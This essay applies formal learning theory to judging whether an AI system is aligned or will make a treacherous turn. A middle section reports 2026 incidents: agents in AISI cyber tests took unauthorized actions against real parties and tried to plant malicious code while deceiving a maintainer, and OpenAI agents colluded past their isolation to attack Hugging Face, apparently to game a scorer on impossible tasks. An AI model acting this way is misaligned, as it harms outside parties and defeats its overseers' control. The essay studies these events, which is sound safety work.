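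For example, an evaluator might answer "finitely often" whenever the last ten entries are all Cs, and "infinitely often" otherwise. The adversary can then write ten Cs followed by a D, and repeat this forever, which makes the evaluator wrong once in every eleven stages. If she required a longer run of Cs after each D, say 20, then 40, then 80, the defections would become rarer but would not stop.

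The adversary is only a way of picking out a stream in K on which a given method fails. No real adversary has to exist, and the system that produces the stream may be indifferent to its evaluator.

Like "basically cooperative", "finitely often" can be divided into refutable pieces. "Infinitely often" cannot, because Kelly's theorem would then supply a reliable method, and the adversary has just shown that there is none. Baltag and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. Their example is not about AI, but applied to AI systems, its possible states are "exactly *n* defections" for each number *n*, plus "infinitely many defections". The possible observations are "at least one defection", "at least two" and so on. For any two of these states, some observation is true in one and false in the other, yet no method identifies the actual state in the limit. So the evaluator can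 fail even when no two of her hypotheses predict the same data.

Adversary arguments of this type go back to the early work on language learning, and computer scientists still use them. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies a learner who sees the elements of an unknown set one at a time and may give a short list of guesses at each step. For some collections of sets, an adversary can defeat even a learner who gives two guesses each time, by switching between sets that fit everything shown so far. A second guess wouldn't help our evaluator, because she has only two possible answers and giving both would rule out neither.

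### One-sided success

She can still achieve half of her goal by returning "finitely often" after every C and "infinitely often" after every D. If the system defects only finitely often, there is a last D, and from the next level on she always returns "finitely often". If it defects infinitely often, each new D makes her return "infinitely often" again, so she never settles on "finitely often". She therefore converges to "finitely often" exactly when it is true. Baltag and colleagues call this *verifying in the limit*, and they show that the hypotheses that can be verified in the limit are exactly the countable disjunctions of verirefutable ones.

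No method settles on "infinitely often" exactly when D appears infinitely often. If one did, the adversary could write a C whenever the method returned "infinitely often" and a D whenever it returned anything else. If the method settled on "infinitely often", the Ds would stop and its answer would be wrong. If it never settled on that answer, the Ds would go on forever, so it should have.

This asymmetry favors the developers, since a system that stops defecting for good will eventually have a permanently favorable verdict. But the evaluator also returns "finitely often" after every C from a system that will keep defecting forever, so when she gives that verdict she cannot tell which kind of system she is evaluating. The verdict also leaves open whether the last defection has already happened.

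She needs more background knowledge to get the other half. Suppose she had a theory of how these failures arise, which implied that a system that defects infinitely often never goes 100 levels in a row without defecting. She could then answer "infinitely often" until she had seen 100 Cs in a row, and "finitely often" from then on. Her answer would always be right in the end, and she could be certain of it once she had seen 100 consecutive Cs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that enough background knowledge can make an unsolvable question solvable. A bound like this is plausible for malfunctions that occur at a steady rate, but much less plausible for a system that is waiting for an opportunity, because such a system has no reason to defect at regular intervals.

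### The incidents of 2026

Hypotheses with exceptions matter in practice because the records of actual AI systems in 2026 included misbehavior. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing number of disclosures that frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions against people and organizations during cybersecurity evaluations.

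One of these disclosures came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted simulated hacking challenges. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

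In the other, larger case, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

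An evaluator recording these events has to decide what each entry stands for. AISI's figures would give her 19 Ds if she counted actions, 10 if she counted runs, and only a few if she counted incidents, because AISI stresses that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

The choice of unit matters for any rule that depends on proportions. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Nine of the ten bad runs were Mythos 5's, about 21 percent of its runs, and one was Sol's, about 3 percent. Each model had 34 runs without an unsanctioned action, so both are basically cooperative by majority vote over runs. But if the evaluator writes one letter per capability level, as she has done so far, and a single unsanctioned action is enough for a D, each model gets a D and its 34 other runs don't affect the record. The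 choice of unit makes no difference for A, because one D refutes it however she counts.

### Is an unsanctioned action a defection?

All of this assumes that the actions should be labeled D. Under the definition used here, a system defects if it acts against the people responsible for it, and it isn't obvious that these agents did.

There is a fair case for leniency in the AISI incident. AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. Nobody had told it not to approach real people, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led it to believe there was no solution within the rules. AISI also cannot say with confidence when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. But the agent's deception was sustained, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

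Commentators have described the same events in ways that would lead to different entries. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls them "genie behavior", which suggests a servant that grants a wish too literally. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". If he is right that the institute was the attacker, it is hard to see why any model should get a D.

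The motive for the Hugging Face attack is similarly hard to determine. According to an early account by OpenAI, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. But after reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their assignment.

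Hugging Face suffered the same break-in on either account, but the two accounts suggest different predictions. Agents that are after answers should cause trouble where answers are stored, while agents that want to fool a scorer should cause trouble wherever they expect to fail automatic grading. Neither account describes a standard treacherous turn.

Writing down a C for that reason would be premature, because the AI in Bostrom's sponsor example is also only trying to do its task, and the outcome is still bad.

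The evaluator therefore risks reasoning in a circle. If she writes D only for actions that spring from bad goals, she has to know the system's goals before she can fill in the record from which she hoped to infer them. If she writes D for every unsanctioned action, she avoids this problem, but then A means only that the system never takes an unsanctioned action. A well-meaning system with poor instructions could fail that test, while a scheming one could pass it for a long time. Formal learning theory doesn't determine which rule she should use. As Schulte explains, the inquirer specifies which hypotheses count as correct for a given stream when she defines her problem, and the theory only helps her find a correct one after that.

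I expect the worst policy is to decide case by case after the fact. Like the ornithologist who explained away every black swan, an evaluator who examines each incident, finds some misconfiguration or missing instruction, and changes the D to a C can call the system aligned whatever it does.

Handing the judgment to a machine doesn't remove the problem. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and it describes them as often unreliable. A comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials and disguised its actions. The first AI analyst failed to state clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst's review of that work suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved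 the action.

A better option may be to use more than two letters to record events, which Kelly's theorem allows. The evaluator can record what the system did, what instructions it had, and whether the task was solvable as set, then compare the combinations that occur with those expected under each rival hypothesis about the system's goals. Some of the excuses then become refutable hypotheses. One is that the agents in the British tests overstepped only when the task was misconfigured. AISI's record already refutes this, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

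## Why counting retractions favors the aligned conjecture

Salmon's complaint that reliability alone permits any conjecture on a clean record still needs an answer. Schulte, in *From Learning Theory to Particle Physics*, credits Kelly with the idea of adding standards of success beyond reliability. The most important is that a method should seldom retract its conjectures.

The evaluator's background knowledge K is again the simple list of A and the T(*k*), without exceptions.

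### One retraction or two

Schulte counts a retraction whenever a method conjectures one of the rival hypotheses at one stage and no longer conjectures it at the next. Moving from A to T(9) or from A to "no opinion yet" is a retraction. Moving from "no opinion yet" to A isn't, because the method had no conjecture to take back.

He motivates counting retractions with Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists stay with a troubled paradigm partly because retraining and retooling are expensive. AI developers face similar costs, since a company that has declared a system aligned may have built products and procedures that rely on that declaration.

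An evaluator who follows the natural projection rule never retracts if the system is aligned. If it turns at level *k*, she retracts once, when she moves from A to T(*k*).

A more suspicious evaluator might conjecture T(5) after two clean levels, perhaps because she expects the system to be strong enough by then.

1. The system cooperates at level 5. This refutes T(5), and she gives it up.
2. The record stays clean. For all she knows the system is aligned, so she has to move to A sooner or later, or her method won't be reliable. Say she does so at level 6.
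3. The system defects at level 9. This refutes A, and she retracts for the second time.

| After level | Latest entry | Natural rule | Suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | no opinion yet |
| 2 | C | A | T(5) |
| 5 | C | A | no opinion yet (first retraction) |
| 6 | C | A | A |
| 9 | D | T(9) (first retraction) | T(9) (second retraction) |

Choosing other levels wouldn't have helped her. If a reliable method conjectures some T(*k*) on a clean record and the record stays clean, then at some level *m* the method must have given up T(*k*) and arrived at A, which requires a retraction. But T(*m* + 1) also fits the record at that point. If it is true, the next entry is a D and the method has to retract again. Every reliable method risks at least one retraction in this riddle, so no method can improve on the natural rule's worst case, and any method that conjectures a level of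 treachery on a clean record has a worse one.

Counting retractions excludes the methods behind Salmon's complaint. One such method follows the natural rule except on the clean record of length 12, where it returns T(1000). On an aligned system it switches from A to T(1000) and back to A, retracting twice before anything has gone wrong. A later D would add a third retraction.

### The worst case and the truth

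A method *minimaxes* retractions if it is reliable and no other reliable method has a smaller maximum number of retractions over the streams in K. The comparison includes only reliable methods because a method that never conjectures anything never retracts anything. In the infinitely iterated riddle, the smallest achievable maximum is one. Schulte's equivalence theorem shows that no reliable method for this riddle meets the stricter standard, which is that no other reliable method dominates it in retractions.

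The natural rule leads to fewer retractions on some streams, but not on all of them. If T(5) is true, the suspicious evaluator never retracts, because the D at level 5 proves her right, while a follower of the natural rule retracts once. If the system is aligned, or turns at level 9, the follower of the natural rule retracts one time fewer than she does. Minimaxing compares methods only by their worst streams, not stream by stream.

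The argument also gives no reason to think that A is probable. Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, defend a preference for simple theories on related grounds, but they warn that simplicity does not indicate truth the way litmus paper indicates pH, and that inferences following such norms can still have an arbitrarily high chance of error. If an evaluator applies the natural rule to a hundred systems that will all turn at levels she has not yet reached, she is wrong about every one of them today. The rule guarantees only that she will change her mind at most once about each system.

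Some philosophers nevertheless treat this kind of guarantee as a basis for belief. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) presents it as an alternative to Bayesianism. On this view, an agent should believe something in light of her evidence only if the belief is part of a method that minimizes changes of mind. Agents in this model may have different "switching tolerances", the number of changes of mind they will accept. The evaluator has no reliable method for her problem unless she tolerates at least one change. If she tolerates exactly one, she can use the natural rule or some more cautious variants of it.

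### Adding speed

She can rule out those cautious variants if she also wants to reach the truth quickly. Schulte measures a method's speed on a stream by its convergence time, the first stage from which it always gives the correct answer. A reliable method is *data-minimal* if no other reliable method is at least as fast on every possible stream and faster on at least one.

He proves that a reliable method is data-minimal exactly when it always takes its current conjecture seriously, meaning that after any record, the method would keep its current conjecture forever on some possible continuation.

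A method fails this test on a record if it has no conjecture there or will drop its conjecture whatever happens next. While this lasts, it has not converged on any stream that continues the record. We can improve the method by finding the nearest longer record on which it makes a conjecture that it would keep on some stream, and having it make that conjecture one stage earlier. The altered method converges one stage sooner on that stream and no later on any other, so a method that fails the test is not data-minimal.

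For the other direction, suppose a method always takes its conjectures seriously and some reliable rival converges faster on one stream. At some record along that stream, the rival has already settled on the truth while the method still conjectures something else. Because the method takes its conjectures seriously, another possible stream continues the same record and makes the method's conjecture true and final. The rival is slower on that stream, so it doesn't dominate the method.

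An evaluator who offers no opinion for the first three levels is therefore not data-minimal. If the system is aligned, she reaches the truth at level 4 instead of level 1. If it is treacherous, she reaches the truth when it turns, just as she would have under the natural rule.

Speed alone doesn't favor A, though. Suppose an evaluator conjectures T(5) from the start, switches to A when she sees a fifth C, and identifies any other treacherous system at its first D. She always takes her conjecture seriously. If T(5) is true, she is right from level 1, while the natural rule is wrong until level 5. She is data-minimal, but she risks a second retraction, and that counts against her.

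Schulte proves in Proposition 11, which he labels "with Kevin Kelly", that in the infinitely iterated riddle the natural projection rule is the only reliable and data-minimal rule that minimaxes retractions. A data-minimal method must have a conjecture at every level. On a clean record, that conjecture can't be any T(*k*), because that would risk two retractions, so it must be A. When the first D appears at level *k*, only T(*k*) is left, and the method has to adopt it at once or lose time.

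A common objection to minimax reasoning is that it favors a guaranteed result and ignores the chance of a better one. Schulte replies that a data-minimal method also keeps the best outcome possible, because at every stage it may never have to retract again.

The natural rule is no longer uniquely best if the evaluator knows a last critical level *m*. Schulte shows that two data-minimal rules then retract at most once, the natural rule and the rule that conjectures T(*m*) until the evidence refutes it. If level 30 is the last level at which a schemer would turn, an evaluator can predict that the system will turn at level 30 until the evidence refutes this. She would retract once if she saw an earlier D, which would identify the true hypothesis, or a C at level 30, which would prove A. By these standards, her prediction of treachery is as good as the natural rule's prediction of alignment.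 The case for A thus depends on her not knowing a last critical level.

### How much caution is allowed

An evaluator who cares more about avoiding error than about converging a few levels sooner may drop data-minimality and keep the other two standards. She may then answer "no opinion yet" for as many clean levels as she likes, provided that she would conjecture A after some finite number of them. She still may not conjecture any T(*k*) while the record is clean.

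She also may not take A back while the record is clean. Suppose she conjectures A at level 4 and grows nervous before level 20, where the system will gain some dangerous new ability. Withdrawing to "no opinion yet" counts as one retraction. If the record stays clean, she must eventually return to A, and a D after that would force a second retraction. If she had said nothing until level 21, she would have risked only one. Under this standard, she can delay her first verdict as long as she likes, but she can't suspend it later out of caution. This seems too strict for real evaluations, in which people learn things that are neither a C nor a D. Schulte's theorems hold K fixed, so they don't cover the case where she discovers at level 10 that her list of possibilities was wrong.

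People who distrust a clean record seldom name a threshold and are more likely to conjecture T, that the system will turn at some point. Whether giving up T counts as a retraction depends on the question they are trying to answer. If the question is "which threshold, if any?", the possible answers are A, T(1), T(2) and so on. T doesn't entail any one of these, so giving it up isn't a retraction under Schulte's definition. If the question is "aligned or not?", T is one of the two answers, and the earlier argument applies unchanged. If the record stays clean, they have to move from T to A, and they would have to return to T if a D then appeared.

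### Ranking hypotheses by elimination

The argument for preferring A has so far followed particular methods along particular streams. A more general procedure ranks the hypotheses themselves and also favors A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this procedure to Apsitis (1994) and to Luo and Schulte (2006).

1. Find every hypothesis on the list that is verifiable. Give these hypotheses rank 0 and remove them.
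2. Among the hypotheses that remain, find those that would be verifiable if the removed ones were impossible. Give these rank 1 and remove them too.
3. Continue with ranks 2, 3 and so on until no further hypothesis qualifies.

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. Each T(*k*) is verifiable, so each has rank 0. Removing them leaves only A, which any record then entails, so A has rank 1.

The ranks, like Schulte's other results, don't depend on vocabulary, so simplicity in this sense is the same for speakers of grue-bleen. The ranks are also related to how long a conjecture stays open to refutation. T(5) can be refuted only until level 5, while A can still be refuted after a clean record of any length.

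When each hypothesis is true on exactly one stream, as here, the ranks determine how many retractions a problem requires. A reliable method with at most *n* retractions exists if and only if the procedure removes every hypothesis and none has a rank above *n*. Suppose that a hypothesis of rank *n* is true and a reliable method has settled on it. Because the hypothesis has rank *n*, the record never excludes every rival of rank *n* − 1 or higher. The stream may therefore turn out to belong to one of these rivals, and the method must then retract. The same can happen with ranks *n* − 2, *n* − 3 and so on down to 0, which makes at least *n* retractions. Conversely, a method can keep to *n* retractions by conjecturing only the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the record, and waiting when there is none, because each retraction then takes it to a lower rank.

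The encyclopedia entry calls a related result an Ockham theorem, after the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. A method is optimal with respect to retractions exactly when it adopts only the uniquely simplest hypothesis compatible with the record and drops that hypothesis only when the evidence refutes it. (Kelly's own Ockham efficiency theorem is more general.) On a clean record the uniquely simplest hypothesis is A, so the evaluator could only conjecture A or stay silent, and once she had conjectured A, she couldn't withdraw it while the record stayed clean.

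The ranking gains a third level if a system that has begun to defect may also return permanently to cooperating. A stream with both switches is verifiable once the second switch occurs, so each of these new hypotheses has rank 0. Each T(*k*) now has rank 1, and A has rank 2. The worst case for the best methods rises to two retractions, in line with Schulte's result that a riddle with at most *n* color changes requires at most *n* retractions.

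Counting retractions favors trust while the record is clean, but it favors pessimism after a defection. After the record CCCD, the simplest remaining hypothesis is T(4), under which the system keeps defecting. A developer who instead conjectures that the system will return to cooperation at level 8 is in the same position as the evaluator who named level 5. If the defections continue past level 8, he has to switch to T(4), and he would have to retract again if the system later returned to cooperation.

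If the system could switch any number of times, no finite record could prove which complete history is true. The procedure would then remove nothing, and minimaxing retractions would give no guidance. Schulte and Chart each discuss other sets of rivals for which the preferred conjecture on a green sample is a grue hypothesis.

### Giving up a truth for a falsehood

When an evaluator moves from A to T(9) because the system has just defected, she replaces a false conjecture with a true one, and it seems harsh to count this against her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Genin and Kelly distinguish such *progressive* changes of mind from *regressive* ones, in which an inquirer gives up a true hypothesis for a false one. (An inquirer may also trade one false hypothesis for another.) Genin and Kelly study the weaker aim of avoiding only regressive changes.

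The encyclopedia entry connects this aim to Plato's *Meno*, in which true opinions are worth little as long as they are liable to run away. In the AI case, a scheming system would benefit from a regressive retraction by an evaluator who rightly suspects it. She watches it behave well at one level after another, decides that her suspicion was unfair, and changes her verdict to "aligned" shortly before it misbehaves.

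Genin and Kelly's formal definition concerns *cycles*. A cycle is a series of conjectures, made on longer and longer records, in which each conjecture contradicts the one before it and the last entails the first. "Not aligned", "aligned", "not aligned" is an example. The records need not be consecutive, so the evaluator can't avoid a cycle by saying "no opinion yet" between conjectures. A reliable method that drops a true conjecture for a false one must later return to the truth, which completes a cycle.

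For the question "aligned or not?", a reliable method that avoids cycles can't answer "not" on a clean record. Suppose it gives that answer after *n* clean levels. If the record stays clean, it must switch to "aligned" at some later level *m*, since the system may be aligned. But T(*m* + 1) is still possible. If it is true, the method was right at level *n* and wrong at level *m*, and it will return to "not" after the D at level *m* + 1. The natural rule is progressive because its only possible change is from "aligned" to "not" at the first D.

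An evaluator with the same aim can be very suspicious when the question is "which threshold, if any?" For example, she could conjecture T(1) before seeing anything, T(2) after one C, T(3) after two, and so on up to T(10) after nine, and then A after the tenth.

- If the system is aligned, she goes through ten false conjectures and arrives at a true one. Each C refuted the conjecture she was giving up.
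- If it turns at level 10 or earlier, she already holds the right conjecture when the D appears, and she keeps it.
- If it turns later, she moves from A, which is false, to the true T(*k*).

She never abandons a true hypothesis, although she may retract eleven times. She could just as well conjecture the first thousand treacherous hypotheses before A. But to be reliable, she must eventually conjecture A and then keep it until a D appears.

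The two questions differ because a clean record refutes each T(*k*) in turn but never refutes T. Genin and Kelly call one hypothesis *simpler* than another if, whenever the first is true, the second is false but no evidence will ever refute the second. A is therefore simpler than T, but it isn't simpler than T(5), because if A is true, the C at level 5 refutes T(5). None of the hypotheses A, T(1), T(2) and so on is simpler than any other of these. Genin and Kelly also prove that a reliable method without cycles conjectures only what is refutable given the current record. Given a clean record, A and every T(*k*) are refutable, but T is not.

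(The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares this order with the elimination ranks in a sentence whose direction seems to be reversed, since it assigns the simpler hypothesis the lower rank. In the entry's own raven example, "all ravens are black" is the simpler hypothesis and has rank 1, while "some raven is not black" has rank 0.)

Genin and Kelly let a method conjecture a disjunction of several answers, such as T. An evaluator who conjectures T, then A, then T(9) has completed a cycle, because T(9) entails T. Oddly, if she must avoid cycles, she may predict on a clean record that the system will turn at level 5, but may not give the general warning that it will turn at some level, even when the question is "which threshold, if any?" Under Schulte's count, by contrast, only the specific prediction counted against her.

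### Choosing the question

An evaluator who works through T(1), T(2) and so on believes at every step that the system is not aligned. Suppose she then moves to A and the system later turns. Her beliefs contain the forbidden cycle if we score them as answers to "aligned or not?", but the same beliefs contain no such cycle if we score them as answers to "which threshold, if any?"

An investigator shouldn't be able to escape criticism by changing which question she is supposed to answer, so the decision that depends on her answer should determine the question. Someone who prepares safeguards for each level needs to know the threshold, while someone who wants to stop monitoring the system altogether needs to know whether it is aligned.

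Sometimes, however, a finer question is an improvement. Genin and Kelly prove that any question that is solvable in the limit has a finer version that some method can solve without cycles. This can matter when the question is whether a system is basically cooperative or basically defecting. No record refutes either answer, so any reliable method can be led through a cycle. A long enough run of Cs will bring it to "basically cooperative", a long enough run of Ds will then bring it to "basically defecting", and more Cs will bring it back.

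Suppose the evaluator still follows the majority vote but also conjectures that the exceptions so far are the only ones. She changes her conjecture only when a new exception refutes it, and she never returns to a refuted conjecture. This method is reliable and has no cycles.

A rule that avoids cycles can still be wrong more often than one that doesn't. If a system will turn at level 9, an evaluator who follows the natural rule answers "aligned" at levels 1 to 8 and is wrong eight times. A suspicious evaluator answers "not aligned" for five levels and switches to "aligned" at level 6. She is wrong only three times, but she completes a cycle when she switches back after the turn. A cautious evaluator gives no opinion for five levels and answers "aligned" from level 6 until the turn. She is also wrong three times, with one retraction and no cycle. An evaluator who mainly fears calling a treacherous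 system aligned can therefore accept the whole argument about retractions and still withhold judgment for a long time, since only the demand for speed would require her to answer "aligned" at level 1.

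## Kelly's Ockham efficiency theorem

If an AI system may switch between cooperating and defecting any number of times, every reliable method has an infinite worst-case number of retractions, so an evaluator cannot use that number to choose between them. Kevin Kelly's Ockham efficiency theorem avoids this problem by comparing methods separately on each class of equally complex data streams.

Kelly asked how a preference for simple theories could help anyone find the truth. *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly 2005) compares Ockham's razor to a broken thermometer. An instrument has to respond to what it measures, but the razor points to a simple theory however complicated the truth is.

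He also thinks the usual Bayesian explanation is circular. Suppose an evaluator gives A and T a probability of one half each, and divides T's half equally among ten critical levels. After nine clean levels, only A and T(10) are left, and A is ten times as probable. But if she had started by giving all eleven hypotheses equal probability, the odds would be even. The record is the same in both cases, so A's advantage comes from the probabilities she started with.

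According to a footnote, Kelly thought of a better argument when he got lost on a trip to Niagara Falls and asked for directions. A local resident can tell any lost driver to take the highway without knowing where the driver lives. A driver who ignores this advice may end up on a mountain track and have to turn around. Taking the highway saves him that U-turn, even if it leads away from his house at first. In Kelly's theory, retractions correspond to U-turns, and the simplest hypothesis corresponds to the highway's entrance ramp.

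### Empirical effects

Kelly's *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007) introduces the theory with curve fitting. A researcher wants to know which powers of *x* occur in an unknown polynomial law. Her measurements are never exact, but she can keep narrowing the margins of error. If the law is a constant, her data will always also fit a line with a very slight slope. If it is a sloping line, her data will eventually be precise enough to exclude every constant. Kelly calls such data an *effect*. The data will still fit a parabola with a very slight curve, and so on to higher powers.

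Kelly reduces curve fitting and similar problems to a list of possible effects, of which only finitely many will ever occur. Any effect that exists will eventually appear, but there is no limit on how long this may take, and an effect that doesn't exist never appears. At each stage the laboratory reports the effects detected so far, and the inquirer has to say what the final set will be. No method could solve the problem if infinitely many effects could also occur, for much the same reason that no method can tell finitely many defections from infinitely many.

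Kelly doesn't apply the theory to AI systems, but a natural choice of effect would be a *switch*, meaning a level at which the system stops cooperating or starts again. A defection at level 1 also counts as a switch. Under A there are no switches, and under each T(*k*) there is exactly one.

In statistical problems, an effect may take very many observations to detect. Kelly describes using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, to decide which of two averages differ from zero. Their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, the procedure starts to favor the answer that both are zero. It detects the larger average at around 30,000 observations and needs millions to detect the smaller. An evaluator would have the same kind of trouble with a system that defected very rarely.

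### Efficiency within a class

Kelly counts the false answers a method gives on a data stream and records the stages at which it retracts. One method does at least as well as another if it gives no more false answers and each of its retractions can be paired with a different retraction by the other method at the same stage or later.

The *complexity* of a stream, given the record so far, is the number of effects still to come. Streams with no further effects form class 0, those with one more form class 1, and so on. Kelly takes this approach from computer science. A program's running time usually has no upper limit over all possible inputs, so computer scientists compare programs by their worst case on inputs of a given length.

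An inquirer can't change her past answers, so Kelly compares her method only with reliable methods that have given the same answers up to now. Her method is *efficient* if no such method has a better worst case in any class. It is *strongly beaten* if one such method has a better worst case in every class that contains streams.

The theorem concerns two rules, Ockham's razor and stalwartness. An inquirer follows Ockham's razor if she answers either with exactly the effects seen so far or with "no opinion yet". She is *stalwart* if, once she gives the simplest answer, she keeps it until a new effect appears.

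The version in *Theoretical Computer Science*, *Ockham's razor, empirical complexity, and truth-finding efficiency* (2007), states that choosing the simplest theory compatible with experience, and keeping it while it remains simplest, is necessary and sufficient for efficiency. In Kelly's companion paper on the puzzle of simplicity, the theorem is that the following conditions are equivalent for any reliable method and any record:

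1. From that record on, the method follows Ockham's razor and is stalwart.
2. From that record on, the method is efficient.
3. From that record on, the method is never strongly beaten.

A reliable method that breaks either rule fails the third condition, because at some point another method has a better worst case in every class at once.

### How the adversary forces retractions

The proof brings back the imaginary adversary who writes the data stream, whom Kelly calls "nature". Given any reliable method and any record, the adversary reveals no new effects for a while. The method must eventually answer that the effects seen so far are the only ones, because otherwise it would never find the truth on a stream with no others. The adversary lets it repeat this answer for any desired number of stages and then reveals one more effect. To remain reliable, the method must eventually retract its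 answer and adopt the enlarged set.

After *n* rounds of this, the method has retracted *n* times on a stream in class *n*. A stalwart Ockham method retracts only when a new effect appears, so it retracts at most *n* times in that class, and no reliable method can guarantee fewer.

If a method conjectures an effect that nobody has seen, the adversary withholds that effect, and the method must eventually retract the conjecture and return to the effects actually observed. This retraction happens before any new effect has appeared, so the adversary can still force *n* more, for a total of *n* + 1 in class *n*. A method that isn't stalwart also makes one extra retraction, when it drops the simplest answer for no reason.

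Kelly illustrates this with a scientist who has to say how many particles a machine will emit, where the number is finite. She has followed Ockham's advice and has already retracted two published reports. After the second particle, she announces "three" to avoid a third retraction. When no particle comes, she thinks of the many failed attempts to detect the ether and goes back to "two", but then the third particle appears.

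Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, point out that an inquirer who conjectures a complex theory too early can be forced back to the simplest theory and then up again through all the intermediate ones. This can happen even if the complex theory is true, in which case she ends where she began, with one more retraction than a colleague who waited.

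Sometimes two answers are tied for simplest. In another of Kelly's examples, the machine emits two kinds of particle, and the scientist can hear one rattling inside without knowing which kind it is. She should say nothing until the particle comes out. Similarly, suppose an evaluator has to say which kinds of misconduct a system will ever display. She can tell from its logs that it has just committed its first act of either sabotage or deception, but not which. If she names one of the two now, she may have to retract it, and she could avoid that by waiting.

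### A system that may switch twice

Suppose an evaluator knows that a system will switch between cooperating and defecting at most twice as its capabilities grow, and has to say how many switches there will be. Zero switches is the aligned hypothesis. One means that the system starts defecting and never stops, and two means that it defects for a while and then cooperates for good.

Two evaluators observe the same system. Neither offers an opinion at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, the first follows Ockham's razor and answers "zero". The second, who has read about treacherous turns, answers "one". The system keeps cooperating, so at level 8 the second evaluator changes her answer to "zero". The system then defects from level 9 to level 14 and cooperates from level 15 on.

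| Level | Entry | Ockham evaluator | Hasty evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | zero | one |
| 8 | C | zero | zero (first retraction) |
| 9 | D | one (first retraction) | one (second retraction) |
| 15 | C | two (second retraction) | two (third retraction) |

If the system had never switched, the Ockham evaluator would never have retracted and the hasty one would have retracted once. If the system had switched only once, at level 9, the Ockham evaluator would have retracted once and the hasty one twice. The hasty evaluator therefore retracts more in the worst case in all three classes.

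As in Schulte's riddle, she does better only if the system turns early enough to prove her right.

A third evaluator might answer "two" at level 3, which is correct for this system. If her method is reliable, it must eventually switch to "zero" if the record stays clean. The adversary can then make it switch to "one" and back to "two", for a total of three retractions.

Since there can be at most two switches here, the overall worst case already favors the Ockham evaluator by two retractions to three. If the system could switch any finite number of times, both overall figures would be infinite, but the comparison within each class would still be *n* to *n* + 1. (The elimination ranks from the previous section run the other way, so that A has complexity 0 but rank 2.)

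The Ockham evaluator may still withhold her opinion for as long as she likes, provided that she would eventually answer.

### Errors and the timing of retractions

If only the number of retractions counts, the hasty evaluator has no reason to correct herself. Suppose she has answered "one" at two clean levels and is wondering whether to go back to "zero". If the record stays clean, she will have to retract once whether she does it now or later, so going back now doesn't reduce her total. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call this an unstable justification for Ockham's razor, because it gives her a reason to stay on the path but none to return after leaving it.

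Taking into account when retractions happen solves the problem, because it makes an early retraction better than a late one. A scientist then has a reason at every stage to start following Ockham's razor, whatever she has done before. This matters in practice because, as Kelly notes, scientists can hardly avoid violating the razor, for instance when nobody thinks of the simplest answer in time.

It isn't obvious that an early retraction is better, since economists often discount later losses. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson answer that retracting early brings an inquirer closer to knowledge, because even a true belief isn't knowledge if true information could still make her give it up. Kelly also gives the more practical reason that the longer she keeps a conclusion, the more she is likely to build on it.

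Errors add less to the argument. In class 0, a method that follows the razor from now on makes no further errors, while one that violates it makes at least one in the worst case. In every higher class, the worst-case number of errors is infinite for all reliable methods, for the same reason that none of them could bound their errors in Schulte's riddle. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson say that retractions are more sensitive than errors to violations of the razor, but not more important.

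This is a serious limitation for an AI evaluator, because calling a treacherous system aligned is an error on a stream with at least one switch. Under the theorem, the best and worst methods do not differ in their errors on such streams.

### Randomized methods

In some games, a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than one who follows a fixed rule. If you always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows this will beat you every time. If you choose each option with probability one third, knowing your strategy doesn't help her. Kelly's 2007 theorem compares only fixed rules, so perhaps an evaluator could do better by choosing at random.

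Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that an evaluator who follows a fixed Ockham rule does as well in the worst case as anyone who randomizes. They count retractions in two ways. *Expected retractions* are the average number of times a method gives up an answer. *Retractions in chance* are the total amount by which the probabilities of its answers fall, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as a tenth of a retraction. On either count, the efficient methods are still exactly those that follow Ockham's razor and are stalwart, with both rules adapted to random answers.

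The adversary's strategy needs little change for randomized methods. Such a method is reliable if the probability that it gives the true answer approaches 1. The adversary waits until the method gives the simplest answer with a probability of 0.99, then reveals an effect and waits until the method gives the next answer with the same probability. By then, the probability of the first answer has fallen by at least 0.98. With stricter thresholds, the adversary can force total retractions as close to one per effect as desired.

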